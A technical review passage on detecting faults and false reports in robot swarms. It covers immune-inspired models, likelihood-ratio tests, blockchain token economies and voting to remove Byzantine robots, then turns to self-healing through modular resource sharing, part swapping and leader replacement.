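Researchers designed all of these methods, except the tunnel method, for sudden faults. They typically broke one or a few robots and left the rest in uniformly good condition, but in practice the whole swarm wears at once. In *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, O'Keeffe (2024) pointed out that leaving worn robots in service makes the swarm a poorer reference for normal behavior.

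O'Keeffe detects faults with the artificial antibody population dynamics model, which adapts a 1986 model of how antibodies in the immune system multiply or die out. An antibody becomes more common when it binds to something and rarer when other antibodies bind to it. In the robots, an "antibody" is a short recording of behaviour. Recordings typical of one robot and unlike its neighbours' multiply, and when one becomes common enough, the robot counts as faulty.

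#### The behaviour samples

Each robot takes six readings a second and groups them into five-second samples of 30 readings. A motor sample contains forward speed, turning speed and power draw. A sensor sample contains only the distance to the nearest robot that it can sense but that cannot sense it, which the robot works out by exchanging data with its neighbours. If a robot's signal reaches only 2 m instead of the full 4 m, a neighbour 2.5 m away will not sense it, and that mismatch reveals the fault. If all sensing is mutual, the value stays at the 4 m maximum.

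The robot keeps a collection of its own samples and adds a new one only if it does not closely resemble an existing one. Each sample has a population, a number that starts at zero. The robot also keeps a running record of its last 50 seconds of behaviour and receives the same kind of record from its neighbours.

#### The population equation

Every 50 seconds, the robot updates the population *x<sub>i</sub>* of each sample *p<sub>i</sub>* according to this rate of change:

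$$\dot{x}_i = m(p_i, W_{\text{self}})\,\bigl(1 + k_1 \max m(p_i, Y)\bigr) - k_2 \sum_{j=1}^{N-1} m(p_i, W_j) - k_3$$

The function *m* measures how closely two recordings match. It starts from a fixed value, subtracts the total difference between the recordings, sets any negative result to zero, and averages over the possible alignments and the kinds of reading. *W*<sub>self</sub> is the robot's recording of its last 50 seconds, and *W<sub>j</sub>* is the same recording for neighbour *j*. All the robots share *Y*, a library of samples from earlier faults. *N* is the number of robots.

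The first part makes a population grow when the sample is typical of the robot's own recent behaviour, and grow faster when the sample resembles a known fault. The sum makes it shrink when the neighbours behave in the same way. The constant *k*<sub>3</sub> makes every population decline steadily, so a brief oddity dies out. For motors, O'Keeffe set *k*<sub>1</sub> at 0.24, *k*<sub>2</sub> at 0.3 and *k*<sub>3</sub> at 1.2. In swarms larger or smaller than ten, *k*<sub>2</sub> changes in proportion so that extra neighbours do not add suppression.

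Suppose a motor sample in a swarm of ten matches the robot's own record with a score of 3, where 4 is the maximum. If each of the nine neighbours matches it with a score of 1, the rate is 3 − 0.3 × 9 − 1.2 = −0.9, and the population shrinks. If each neighbour's score is only 0.2, the rate is 3 − 0.54 − 1.2 = 1.26, and the population grows. In the second case, a library sample that matches with a score of 1 would raise the first term from 3 to 3.72 and the rate to 1.98.

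The robot deletes a sample if its population falls below zero, and the model classes the robot as faulty if a population rises above 1. Without help from the library, three neighbours that match a sample as well as the robot does are enough to stop the sample's population growing, so several robots with the same fault can keep one another from being detected.

Each robot runs the model on itself, using its neighbours' records as the standard. A robot with a frozen program would not run the model, so it could not detect its own software hang. O'Keeffe tested only motor and sensor faults, which leave the computer working.

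#### Choosing when a robot counts as faulty

O'Keeffe scored the condition of each motor and sensor from 1 (perfect) to 0 (completely worn out). To find when a robot should return for maintenance, he first simulated ten foraging robots that knew their own condition perfectly, and varied the score at which they returned to base. They collected the most when they returned at a score between 0.7 and 0.8. Returning earlier interrupted the work too often, and at 0.3 or below some robots could no longer get back. He chose 0.75 as the target.

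Tuning the model to that target was difficult. A robot at 0.76 behaves almost exactly like one at 0.74, yet flagging the one at 0.76 counts as a false alarm. When an automatic method tuned an early version to avoid every such false alarm, the model detected real faults far too late. O'Keeffe eventually chose the settings by hand, noting that a proper choice would have to weigh the costs of repairs, lost time and lost robots, which differ from one use to another.

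#### What the model detected

In one set of simulations, one robot wore out while the other nine were in acceptable condition. O'Keeffe compared one version with an empty library, a second whose library held the faults the first had found, and a third whose library came from the second. The table gives the range of median results across three levels of wear in the other nine robots. "Faulty time detected" is the share of a robot's time at or below 0.75 during which the model flagged it.

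| Library | Motor condition at detection | Faulty time detected (motor) | Sensor condition at detection | Faulty time detected (sensor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.40–0.53 | 64–78% | 0.53–0.61 | 79–85% |
| One round of past faults | 0.54–0.60 | 79–86% | 0.55–0.63 | 84–86% |
| Two rounds of past faults | 0.57–0.60 | 82–86% | 0.64–0.74 | 93–100% |

The library clearly helps the robots find motor faults earlier, and most of the gain comes from the first round. For sensors, the two-round version raised roughly as many false alarms as correct ones in further tests, although it looks best in the table. The sensor samples contain only one kind of reading, and each addition to the library moved the boundary closer to healthy behaviour. O'Keeffe therefore used two rounds for motors and one for sensors.

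These versions then ran in swarms where every robot was wearing out. They detected motor faults at a median condition of 0.63 and sensor faults at 0.52. By O'Keeffe's formulas, a wheel at 0.63 still turns at about 79% of top speed, and a sensor at 0.52 still reaches about 2.9 m of its original 4 m, so a typical faulty robot could still get back to base. But the motor results varied widely. In one run, the most worn robot in the open arena finished with one motor at 0.41, and the most worn robot in the arena with corridors had one at 0.35, not far above the level at which robots become stranded.

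The motor check needs at least five robots. In smaller groups, a robot's neighbours do not show enough of the range of normal behaviour, so the model flags healthy robots as faulty. With five robots, false alarms nearly disappeared, and adding more made no consistent difference. A robot in a large swarm would therefore not need to compare itself with every other robot. In the harder foraging task, robots have to wait if they lose their chain of contact with base, so the motor check can run only when at least five are moving at once.

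The model also caught some sudden breakdowns. It flagged a robot with one or two dead motors for the whole run in swarms of every size tested. A dead sensor was harder to find with an empty library. The model detected it consistently only once the swarm had ten robots, because in smaller groups the faulty robot spent more time out of range of the neighbours that could expose it. When O'Keeffe suddenly cut sensor condition to two thirds of its starting value, the model usually flagged nothing.

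O'Keeffe compared the antibody model's results for dead motors and sensors with published results for three other detection methods, including that of Tarapore and others (2017). The score combined missed faults and false alarms, with 1 being perfect. For dead motors, the antibody model and two of the other methods reached a median of 1, and the method of Tarapore and others scored about 0.8 to 0.85. For a dead sensor, the antibody model scored 1 and the other three scored between 0.4 and 0.7. O'Keeffe called the comparison informal because the swarms differed in size and task.

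#### What detection was worth to the swarm

To test the model in practice, O'Keeffe measured how much a swarm could collect as its robots wore out, using the model to determine when they returned for maintenance. O'Keeffe compared this with an ideal swarm whose robots had exact information about their condition and returned at the best possible moment. The table shows the median amount collected as a share of the ideal swarm's total.

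| Setting | 10 robots | 20 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Open, position known | 80% | 70% |
| Open, chain to base | 89% | 90% |
| Corridors, position known | 97% | 85% |
| Corridors, chain to base | 95% | 85% |

The average is about 86% of what perfect detection achieves in a swarm that is wearing out. Comparing against a swarm free of faults would be stricter. When robots knew their own position, none ran out of power away from base in the 15-minute runs. In the harder task a few did, and many others ended with motors far below the condition at which the model should have flagged them. The model could not check robots that were waiting for contact, because they were not moving. Some robots that it flagged could not return because their chain to base had broken.

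The simulated wear was much faster than real wear and continued even when a robot stood still, which made the harder task harsher than it would be in practice. O'Keeffe left tests on real hardware to future work. O'Keeffe's 2025 comparison of early return with shutdown used the same model, also only in simulation.

#### Which motor is it?

The model keeps motor and sensor samples apart, so a correct detection also shows which of the two is at fault. That is easy in a simulation where motor faults do not affect the sensors. O'Keeffe also tested whether the model could tell if the left motor, the right motor or both had worn out. This is harder because two equally worn motors still drive a robot straight, and two slightly worn motors can together draw as much power as one good motor and one bad one.

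As in the 2018 system, the diagnosis comes from past cases. O'Keeffe assumed that maintenance reveals the true cause of each fault, so every sample in the library is labeled with its cause. When the model detects a new fault, the diagnosis is the label of the library sample that matches it best.

Of the diagnoses the model made, 79% were correct, 12% were wrong, and 9% were for robots that were not faulty. Excluding that last group, 87% were correct. However, both motors had worn below the limit in about three quarters of all detections, so a system that always answered "both" would have been right most of the time. Many detections received no diagnosis because the library had no similar sample. The results support using the method for a first sorting of faults more than for reliably deciding which motor to replace.

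### Faults that come and go

A fault can end before any of these methods responds. The antibody model updates every 50 seconds, for example, while a burst of radio interference or a brief loss of satellite positioning may last only a second. Such an intermittent fault can leave no trace except the wrong information the robot has passed on. Oğuz and colleagues, at the Free University of Brussels (ULB), designed a method for such faults, using simulated formations with a leader. Apart from the leader and its first follower, each robot takes position data from two "parents" that are closer to the leader.

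#### Backup paths

The robots prepare before anything goes wrong. Each one looks for a backup parent, which must be within radio range, closer to the leader in the chain of command and not already one of its parents. It chooses the candidate that offers the cheapest route to the leader. Every robot *i* keeps an estimate *s<sub>i</sub>* of the cost of its route and repeatedly moves it towards

$$s_i = \min_j \,(s_j + a_{ij})$$

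where *j* runs over the candidates and *a<sub>ij</sub>* is the cost of using robot *j* as the next step. The cost rises when robot *j* already serves many others, which spreads the traffic. The leader's estimate is fixed at zero. Oğuz and colleagues proved that, as long as the network stays the same for long enough, the estimates settle on a single solution that gives each robot its cheapest backup route. No robot needs a map of the whole network.

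In simulated formations of 20 robots, about 90% of the robots with short main routes found a backup that was equally short or one step longer. When the team then removed five to nine robots at random, the rest reorganised and always found new backup routes, usually no more than one or two steps longer than the main ones.

#### The likelihood-ratio test

A robot now receives the same information by more than one route, and it compares them with a likelihood ratio:

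$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{\Pr(\text{parent's data} \mid \text{fault})}{\Pr(\text{parent's data} \mid \text{no fault})}$$

The robot computes the bottom of the fraction by assuming that its parent's data follow the same distribution as the data from the backup path. It computes the top by fitting a separate distribution to the parent's data alone. When the two sources agree, both distributions fit the parent's data about equally well. When a fault shifts the parent's data away from the backup data, the separate distribution fits much better and the ratio rises.

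The robot calculates a ratio for each backup path and sets its alarm limit from the median and spread of these ratios. If at least half of them exceed the limit, the robot declares a fault and takes its data from a backup path. It returns to the main path when the median ratio falls below a separate recovery limit. A timer blocks another switch for a set period so that the robot does not keep switching between paths.

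When two sources disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong. Oğuz and colleagues resolve this by assuming that the leader and at least one path are free of faults, but they acknowledge that both assumptions may fail in real missions.

#### Accuracy and false alarms

They tested the method on 20-robot formations that followed a moving leader while faults occasionally shifted the position data. They varied how often faults occurred and ran each condition 20 times. The following results are from runs with little radio noise.

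| | One faulty parent | Two faulty parents |
|---|---|---|
| Faults detected at a fault rate of 1% | about 27% | under 40% |
| Fault rate at which the robots detect half | 20% | 5% |
| False alarms at a fault rate of 1% | 33% | 21% |
| Fault rate above which false alarms drop below 10% | about 35% | 15% |

The method works best when faults are frequent. When they are rare, it misses a larger share of them and raises more false alarms. In a comparison, the leader received every robot's measurements and applied the best possible statistical test. This central test's detection rate was 10 to 30 percentage points higher when faults were very rare or noise was heavy. The gap shrank to a few points once faults were moderately common, and when faults were frequent and noise was low, the robots' own method raised fewer false alarms than the central test.

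The 200-robot formation had collapsed within 25 seconds without countermeasures. The method kept nearly every robot in place while each had a 10% chance of a fault per second. When the team raised that chance to 35% for 20 seconds, about half of the robots drifted away for good, and by 100 seconds only a little over 30 remained in formation.

Oğuz and colleagues explain that more faults can go undetected in a burst even though the method catches a larger share of them. Their own example does not quite support this, because a 10% fault rate with 60% detected leaves 4% undetected, while a 35% rate with 90% detected leaves 3.5%. That would account for a continuing loss of robots but not a faster one, so some other effect probably contributes. The experiments were all simulations and covered only faults that shift the data by a fixed amount. Readings that freeze or jump would need separate tests.

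### Recognising what the whole swarm is doing

Robots can also look for faults by checking whether they agree about what the group is doing. *SyncSBC* (Raveendra, Mattson and Brown, 2026) describes such a system, built at the University of Utah for HeRo+ robots, small two-wheeled machines that measure the distance to whatever is directly ahead. The robots can gather in one place, circle their common centre or spread out.

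Each robot runs a neural network that uses the robot's recent distance readings to estimate which of the three behaviours the swarm is performing. The network was trained on eight simulated robots and was right more than 95% of the time on data not used in training. A single estimate can still be early or wrong, so a robot accepts an estimate only once it is stable.

The robots then compare beliefs by radio. In one version, a robot marks a behaviour as settled only if it holds that belief itself and its neighbours have also marked it as settled. In the other, the robots keep a shared list of which of them support each behaviour. Both versions are mainly meant to let a swarm change behaviour together without a controller. In a test with eight real robots, the robots switched less than three seconds apart, compared with more than 15 seconds for a method designed only to reach agreement.

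Fault detection is a by-product of this exchange. A robot raises its estimate of the chance that it is anomalous if it keeps rejecting a behaviour its neighbours have marked as settled, or keeps disagreeing with the largest group on the list. The researchers tested this in two runs on the real robots. In one, they halted a single robot while the others spread out. In the other, they gave two robots different control programs from the rest. The altered robots' estimates rose in both runs.

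Two demonstrations are too few to show how often the system would miss a fault or flag a healthy robot. The network also recognises only the behaviours in its training data. Like the antibody model, the system has each robot assess itself, so it can help when a robot's wheels have stopped but its computer still runs, but not when its software hangs. The system detects a halted robot and a robot running the wrong program in the same way, as disagreement with the others, so the swarm would still need diagnostic tests or stored cases to tell a dead motor from a software error.

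## When the diagnosis is wrong or a robot lies

A swarm acts on its own diagnoses, so a wrong one can leave a fault in place, take a working robot out of service, or cause the whole group to rely on bad data. Errors are hardest to avoid when faults are rare, when every robot has the same fault, or when a robot sends false information.

### False alarms

A swarm of 100 robots, each with a mean time between failures of eight hours (the figure Bjerknes and Winfield used for their e-pucks), has 12.5 failures an hour, or about 0.2 a minute. If a detector checks every robot once a minute, misses no fault and wrongly flags 1% of the working robots, it raises about 0.2 true alarms and one false alarm a minute, so only about one alarm in six is real. Most alarms are false because the checks cover about 480 working robots for every one that has just failed.

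Acting on every alarm would take many healthy robots out of service. If each flagged robot had to restart for 11 minutes, about a dozen would be unavailable at any time, and ten of those would have had no fault. If the swarm permanently shut down every robot it flagged, it would lose half its members in about 57 minutes, compared with five and a half hours from real failures alone.

The swarm could wait for two alarms in a row, which would delay its response by a minute. If the detector's mistakes were independent, this would cut false alarms to about one every 100 minutes, and 95% of alarms would be real. But mistakes often persist. A healthy robot climbing a slope draws unusual power for several minutes, so the second check repeats the first error.

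The 1% false-alarm rate in this example is fair to existing methods. In O'Keeffe's simulations, the motor check with a library of past faults raised fewer than one false alarm per 15-minute run in groups of more than five robots. For ten robots, each checked every 50 seconds, that is fewer than one in about 180 checks. Most of its alarms were real, largely because the simulated motors wore out within minutes. If each robot instead failed once every eight hours, a detector that raised one false alarm in 180 checks would be right only about one time in four when it reported a fault.

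The response to an alarm should therefore depend on how much harm it does if the alarm is false. Weak evidence is enough to justify an extra test manoeuvre, which does little harm, but shutdown needs much stronger evidence. Making the detector less sensitive is risky, because one undetected faulty robot can hold the whole group in place.

### Faults that every robot shares

Many detectors treat whatever most robots do as normal. If dust settles on every sensor, or a bad software update reaches every robot, these detectors count the faulty behavior as normal and flag no robot.

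O'Keeffe tested the antibody model in a swarm of ten robots, with between one and ten of them wearing out together. With up to five worn robots, the motor check still raised few false alarms. With six or more, it raised more, especially in the versions with a library. Robots with similar wear suppressed one another's alarms, which delayed detection until one of them behaved differently enough from the rest. When most of the swarm had worn motors, the few good robots became the outliers, and the model could flag them instead. The swarm could then send those good robots for repair while the worn ones kept working.

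In another test, some or all of the robots suddenly lost a third of their motor condition, which is closer to what a bad update might do. As more robots lost condition, the version without a library detected the fault less of the time. Even with a library, the model tolerated most of the worn robots once they were the majority. O'Keeffe sees a possible advantage in this, because robots that are all slowed by rough ground don't need repair. But a detector that only compares robots with one another cannot distinguish rough ground from ten bad motors.

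O'Keeffe suggests that a well-calibrated library could overcome the problem, because its examples of faults do not depend on what the swarm is doing now. But by the model's equation, at the settings O'Keeffe used for motors, a perfect match in the library only raises the number of identical neighbours needed to suppress an alarm from three to four. In a swarm of ten robots that all share one fault, each robot has nine. The library did improve detection in the simulations, probably because the robots had worn to different degrees and so did not behave identically.

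Comparing several sources of data has the same weakness. Oğuz and colleagues use backup paths that need at least one sound route to the leader, and they left faults that hit many robots at once to future work. The favourable odds for large voting swarms assume that robots fail independently, so they don't hold for shared faults such as a bad update, which can push 48 robots past their limit as easily as 12.

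To catch such faults, a swarm needs an outside standard, such as Millard's simulation of a healthy robot or a fixed limit on power draw. Designers can also make the robots less alike. *Swarm Oracle* proposes using robots from several owners, so that one maker's mistake or bias does not reach all of them. If one owner runs the whole swarm, engineers could update a few robots at a time and compare them with those still running the old software.

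### Robots that send false information

A Byzantine robot sends false or inconsistent information because it is faulty or hostile. Researchers treat the two cases together because other robots often cannot tell them apart. For example, a robot with a dirty sensor and one under an attacker's control may send the same wrong number.

One defence is to let robots accuse each other. Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale*, simulated robots that follow a moving target and tell one another where it is. A robot accuses another when the other's report contradicts its own observations, for example when it reaches the reported place and finds no target. The accusations spread through the swarm. The other robots cannot know whether the accuser or the accused is at fault, so they pair accusers with accused robots, making as many pairs as possible without using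 any robot twice, and ignore reports from both robots in each pair.

In an example with seven robots, two Byzantine robots reported false targets. The swarm blocked both, but it also blocked two sound robots, including the one that had seen the real target. The method needs one sound robot to accuse each Byzantine robot, and it blocks both the accuser and the accused. In a simulation with 200 sound and 100 Byzantine robots, the swarm eventually tracked the target almost without error, but by this rule about half the sound robots would have been blocked.

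Wardega and colleagues assumed that a sound robot never accuses another sound robot, and left mistaken accusations to future work. In a large swarm, a detector that wrongly flags even 1% of sound robots would break this assumption within minutes.

### Making false reports expensive

In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) made robots pay tokens to report. They used up to 24 real Pi-pucks, which are e-pucks with a small added computer. The robots wandered over a floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on what percentage of the tiles were white (the correct answer was 25%). Each robot sampled the floor once a second and exchanged data only with robots within about 10 cm.

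The robots kept a blockchain, a shared record of which every robot stores a copy. It grows in blocks, and each block contains a mathematical fingerprint of the one before, so any change to an old entry is detectable. A smart contract, which is a program stored in the record that every robot runs with the same result, managed the tokens as follows:

1. Each robot can claim 20 tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so these payments become steadily rarer.
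2. A robot must stake 40 tokens to report an estimate.
3. When the contract has as many estimates as there are robots, it discards those too far from the swarm's current estimate and averages the rest. It accepts all estimates in the first round because it has nothing to compare them with.
4. Robots with accepted estimates get their stakes back and share the stakes of those whose estimates the contract discarded.

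If the contract accepts 13 of 16 estimates, the three robots whose estimates it rejects lose 120 tokens in total, and the other 13 gain about 9.2 each. Byzantine robots soon run out of tokens and can no longer report. In simulated runs of ten hours, each one sent about five estimates in the first hour and about two in the next nine hours.

Strobel and colleagues ran each setting five times with real robots and 20 times in simulation. Without Byzantine robots, the median error was 0.6 percentage points, about the same as for a plain average. When nine of the 24 robots always reported 0% white, the median error stayed below 2.2 points, whereas a plain average would be off by about nine. The swarm took longer to agree because fewer estimates were usable. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them Byzantine, the median error stayed below three points.

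How many Byzantine robots the system tolerates depends on the cut-off for discarding estimates. Strobel and colleagues give it as 20 percentage points. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same Brussels laboratory, gives it as 10. The results fit the lower figure better. With nine robots reporting 0% and 15 reporting about 25%, the first average is about 15.6%. A cut-off of 20 points would accept the false reports in every round. A cut-off of 10 would reject them and only just accept the sound ones, which are 9.4 points from the average. A tenth Byzantine robot would lower the first average to 14.6%, and a typical sound estimate would then be rejected too. Nine of 24 may therefore be close to the limit for this kind of false report.

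#### Byzantine robots that stay within the rules

A robot that always reports 0% is easy to detect. Strobel and colleagues recognised that a robot could instead keep its reports just inside the cut-off and slowly bias the estimate, but they expected sound robots to outweigh it. When Zakir and colleagues simulated robots that reported nine points below the current average, the estimate drifted towards zero.

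A malicious robot can also earn the swarm's trust before it tries to abuse it. *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024) describes robots that jointly train a shared model and earn tokens for good contributions. Some Byzantine robots sent good models at first, intending to use the tokens later to manipulate the result. They consistently earned more than the sound robots, especially when there were three or more of them. A token balance shows how often the swarm has accepted a robot's reports, but it is a poor guide to what the robot will send next.

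*Swarm Oracle* tested a harder case, in which four of 12 robots attacked together while the swarm tried to agree on the colour of a landmark. None of the short trials with real robots ended in a wrong agreement. The attackers took control in five of 400 longer simulated runs, finishing with more than 60% of the tokens. In the other runs their influence shrank, and the average time to reach agreement fell from 6 minutes to 3.7 minutes after about five agreements.

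Some attackers parked in front of the landmark and formed a wall that kept other robots away. They lost tokens more slowly than robots that sent false reports, because the contract can only evaluate what is recorded.

### Voting robots out

The 2023 system had a fixed list of members. Zakir and colleagues studied open swarms, which robots can join during a mission. These are easier to infiltrate, and one attacker may try to join under many identities (a Sybil attack). The researchers governed their swarm with a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose rules run as smart contracts.

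New robots join without a check or a vote, but only at a limited rate. They cannot vote until the swarm has accepted a set number of their estimates, and Zakir and colleagues compared requirements of one and ten. Robots vote on whom to remove. Roughly every eight minutes, each robot examines the others' recent estimates. It first looks for three or more that are nearly identical, which could indicate collusion, and if it finds none, it looks for outliers. If at least half the eligible robots, and no fewer than five, propose a removal, each submits a list of suspects. The contract removes any robot that is on at least half the lists and has at least five votes, and divides its tokens among the robots that voted against it.

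The simulations covered three situations for an hour each, with ten runs per setting. Some Byzantine robots always reported 0%, and others used the subtler nine-point method.

| Starting swarm | Robots that join | Probation of ten estimates | Probation of one estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 robots, 4 of them Byzantine | Three for each removal, half of them Byzantine | Fewer sound robots expelled; subtle attackers stay at about a third of the swarm | More sound robots expelled; subtle attackers also stay at about a third |
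| 12 sound robots | Two at 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes and two for each removal, all Byzantine | Byzantine share peaks at up to 80%, then falls below 33% | Byzantine share reaches up to 100% and stays high |
| 12 sound robots | Further robots at the same intervals and two for each removal, half of them Byzantine | Swarm ends at almost twice its size; subtle attackers almost disappear | More attackers remain |

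With the longer probation, the swarm recovered even when four in five of its members were Byzantine, because the newcomers could not vote yet. The test was easier than a real attack, since no new Byzantine robots arrived in the last 15 minutes. With the short probation, attackers soon voted out the original robots. Only those robots could add blocks to the record, so the record stalled, which also stopped the votes that might have corrected the mistake.

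Zakir and colleagues also ran the takeover test on real robots, once for each of four settings, starting with eight robots. The swarm's size changed in roughly the same way as in simulation. These single runs show that the system works on real hardware, but they give little evidence of how often it would fail.

### The price of having no judge

These systems need no central authority, so an attacker cannot take over the swarm by capturing one robot or a base station. Each robot signs its reports, so each report can be traced to the robot that sent it. Because every robot holds a copy of the record, inspectors can recover the history from a single surviving robot.

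The blockchain software puts a modest load on a Pi-puck. In an hour-long run with eight real robots, it took an extra 26% of processor capacity and up to 16% of memory. A simulated swarm of 120 robots produced a record of about 74 megabytes in ten hours. Simpler robots, such as those with no memory that gathered into a cluster, could not run the software. Blocks are at least 15 seconds apart, too slow for avoiding collisions. A swarm with one owner and a dependable link to base could probably do the same job with less computing.

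Majority capture is more serious. If Byzantine robots make up more than half the robots that write the record, nobody can trust its contents, and Strobel and colleagues knew of no method of agreement that tolerates a larger share. An attacker may need fewer robots if the swarm splits into groups that are out of contact, since a minority of the swarm can be a majority in one group. A bad update could also create a Byzantine majority without an attacker, and the contract would then penalise the remaining sound robots for disagreeing.

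Sound robots can also be penalized when the majority is sound. In one run by Strobel and colleagues, two sound robots sent poor estimates early on, when they had sampled little of the floor. They lost their stakes and earned far fewer tokens than the other sound robots. In the voting system, such a robot could lose its place in the swarm. The rule against collusion makes this more likely as sound robots converge on the right answer, because their estimates become nearly identical. All the sound robots in the experiments used the same detection rule, so they tended to make the same mistake, and a majority vote offered little protection.

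An expelled robot cannot appeal, and the others ignore its messages. Zakir and colleagues let each voter keep its reasons private so that attackers could not learn how to avoid detection, but this secrecy would also make a wrong expulsion hard to contest. Zakir and colleagues suggest requiring several votes spread over time, or letting people pause and review decisions, but they tested neither. *Swarm Oracle* reduces a robot's influence for bad reports instead of expelling it, and lets the robot earn that influence back. This helps a robot whose sensor has been cleaned, but it gives a hostile robot the same chance.

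## Self-healing: replacing parts, regrouping and returning for repair

A robot expelled by the swarm does no more work, even if its only fault was a flat battery. Self-healing aims to recover the lost function instead, and researchers use the term for repairs at four levels. A material can close its own cuts. A robot's body can replace a broken part or work around it. A group can rebuild its structure after losing a member, even its leader. A swarm can also protect its task by recharging weak robots or sending worn ones back to base. A repair at one level does not replace a repair at another. A group that rebuilds its structure after losing a robot still has one robot fewer, and a robot with a healed skin may still have a broken motor.

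### Materials that close their own wounds

Some of the flexible materials used in soft robots can close a cut without help, while others need a trigger. According to the review *Toward Autonomous Self‐Healing in Soft Robotics*, extra healing components make a robot heavier and increase its energy use. This can be a serious problem for swarm robots, which carry their own batteries, but it matters little for a robot on a power cable. Water, sunlight or air might trigger healing without using the robot's energy.

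Living tissue gives the clearest demonstration of self-healing. *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics*, another review, describes how Blackiston and others cut about halfway through xenobots, which are small balls of frog embryo cells. The surrounding cells moved towards the wound, its edges contracted, and the cut closed within 15 minutes. Every xenobot survived without further intervention. This kind of healing repairs tissue or skin, but it can't fix a worn motor or a flat battery, which are the faults that hold up a swarm.

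### Bodies that share resources

Modular robots offer a way to deal with such faults. Their bodies are made of repeated units called modules, each with its own battery, motors and computer. This makes them adaptable but fragile. *Memento Mori*, a thesis from EPFL, the Swiss federal technology institute in Lausanne, explains that each added module is another part that can break, and that one broken module can disable some or all of the robot. A modular robot therefore has failures as often as a large group of robots does, and each can be as serious as the failure of a single machine.

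In 2026, Jamie Paik's team at EPFL showed a way for a modular robot to keep working without replacing a failed module. Their robot, Mori3, had four triangular modules that fold against one another like origami. EPFL's *Resource-sharing boosts robotic resilience* describes how the researchers cut off the central module's battery power, wireless communication and sensing. A dead module in that position would normally block the movement of the other three. Instead, the neighbouring modules supplied all three resources, and the robot walked to a barrier, changed shape and passed underneath.

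The team found that the modules had to share everything, because when they shared only one or two resources, the robot still became less reliable as it gained modules. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that every module needs power, communication and sensing, each of which has a one in ten chance of failing in each module during a mission, and that one working source of a shared resource is enough for the whole robot. With *n* modules, the chance that the robot keeps everything it needs is 0.9<sup>3*n*</sup> without sharing, 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>(1 − 0.1<sup>*n*</sup>)<sup>2</sup> if the modules share two resources, and (1 − 0.1<sup>*n*</sup>)<sup>3</sup> if they share all three.

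| Modules | No sharing | Two resources shared | All three shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.66 | above 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.35 | above 0.99 |

Each extra module is a spare if the modules share all three resources, but adds risk if they share only two, because the third can still fail in any of them. The calculation is optimistic, because one battery could not power ten modules for long and the connections between modules can also fail. But sharing power does help in practice. Holdcroft's *3PAC* described a connector with three electrical contacts that let a simple modular robot run up to 62% longer.

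The Mori3 test covered a module that had lost its supplies but could move again once other modules restored them. Power from other modules would not free a jammed hinge. The researchers also chose which module to disable, and the robot's modules were already joined. EPFL suggests extending the idea to swarms, but the robots would need new hardware to dock with one another and share energy and data.

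### Bodies that swap parts

Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues built robots that can drop a dead part and pick up another (*Robot Metabolism*, 2024). They define robot metabolism as a robot's ability to grow or repair itself, alone or with help from robots made of the same parts, while taking in only energy and robot parts. Columbia Engineering, whose researchers led the work, says robots need to look after themselves because people will not be able to maintain them all.

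The robots are built from Truss Links, 280-gram bars that can each extend from 28 cm to 43 cm. A magnetic ball at each end turns freely, so links can join at a wide range of angles. When a link contracts fully, it pulls the magnets back inside their shells and detaches. Six links can form a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. A seventh can hang inside it as a walking stick, which made the robot about two thirds faster on a 10-degree slope.

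In the repair experiment, the dead part was the link that served as the robot's walking stick. Each link is programmed to contract and detach when its battery runs low. The tetrahedron first crawled to a spare link and attached itself to it. The dead link then detached and rolled down the slope. The robot toppled over twice to get the spare into position, lifted it, swung it inside and was walking with it a little over six minutes after the sequence began.

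The definition of robot metabolism rules out physical help from outside but allows human control. In every physical experiment, an operator at a keyboard drove the links or started fixed movement scripts. The operator also needed a lot of practice. Folding a flat arrangement of six links into a tetrahedron took 37 attempts, during which the team kept adjusting the floor and an obstacle for the robot to lean on. The first success came on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment. With another robot lifting the links from above, the team ran 61 trials and succeeded in three of the last ten.

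Folding is hard because a flat robot can hardly push itself upwards. *Exploring Environment Exploitation for Self-Reconfiguration in Modular Robotics* (Wyder, Bae and colleagues, 2025) gives the force required as the weight divided by the sine of the angle at which the links already rise. At 1 degree this is 57 times the weight, at 10 degrees about six times, and at 30 degrees twice. The robots therefore need a ramp, a ledge or a gap overhead to get started, and a tetrahedron that fell apart on level ground could not easily rebuild itself. This later work also relied on an operator and fixed scripts, and left automatic control to future work.

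Wyder and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes with random motor commands to see what the links would do without an operator. The links formed the flat six-link shape in 44% of runs, partly because they started close together, but never formed a tetrahedron. The team argued that more runs would eventually produce one, which is plausible. But with no successes in 2,000 runs, the chance is probably below about 0.15% per run, too low to be useful for repair.

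The team also dropped three shapes off a 30 cm ledge and tried to put them back together. The triangle often stayed intact. A three-pointed star came apart completely, and in one run the operator rebuilt it in about three minutes. The flat six-link shape broke in two and took more than four minutes to rejoin. Several other attempts failed, some because links rolled away down the ramp. The team gave examples of success for each shape but no success rate. The drops tested only whether the links could be reconnected, because nothing inside them had broken.

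### Groups that replace their leader

A group with a leader can coordinate better than one without, but it needs a way to survive the leader's failure. In *Mergeable nervous systems for robots*, Mathews, Christensen and colleagues (2017) used marXbots, which can grip one another and act as one larger robot. The connected robots form a tree. The robot at the root, called the brain, makes the decisions, and every other robot receives commands through its parent. Each robot keeps a map of itself and all the robots below it. If the tree breaks, the top robot of each piece already has the information it needs to lead that piece.

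When the brain fails, the robots replace it as follows:

1. The brain normally sends out a regular signal, called a heartbeat, which also specifies what the units should do if they detect a fault. Each unit acknowledges the signal and passes it on.
2. When the heartbeat stops, the units attached to the brain treat it as failed. Units further down wait longer, so that they do not all react to the same fault.
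3. The units attached to the brain let go of it, and each becomes the brain of its own piece.
4. The pieces join up again. When one piece attaches to another, its brain hands over control to the brain of the piece it joins.
5. A single message passes up the tree and adds the new units to the brain's map.

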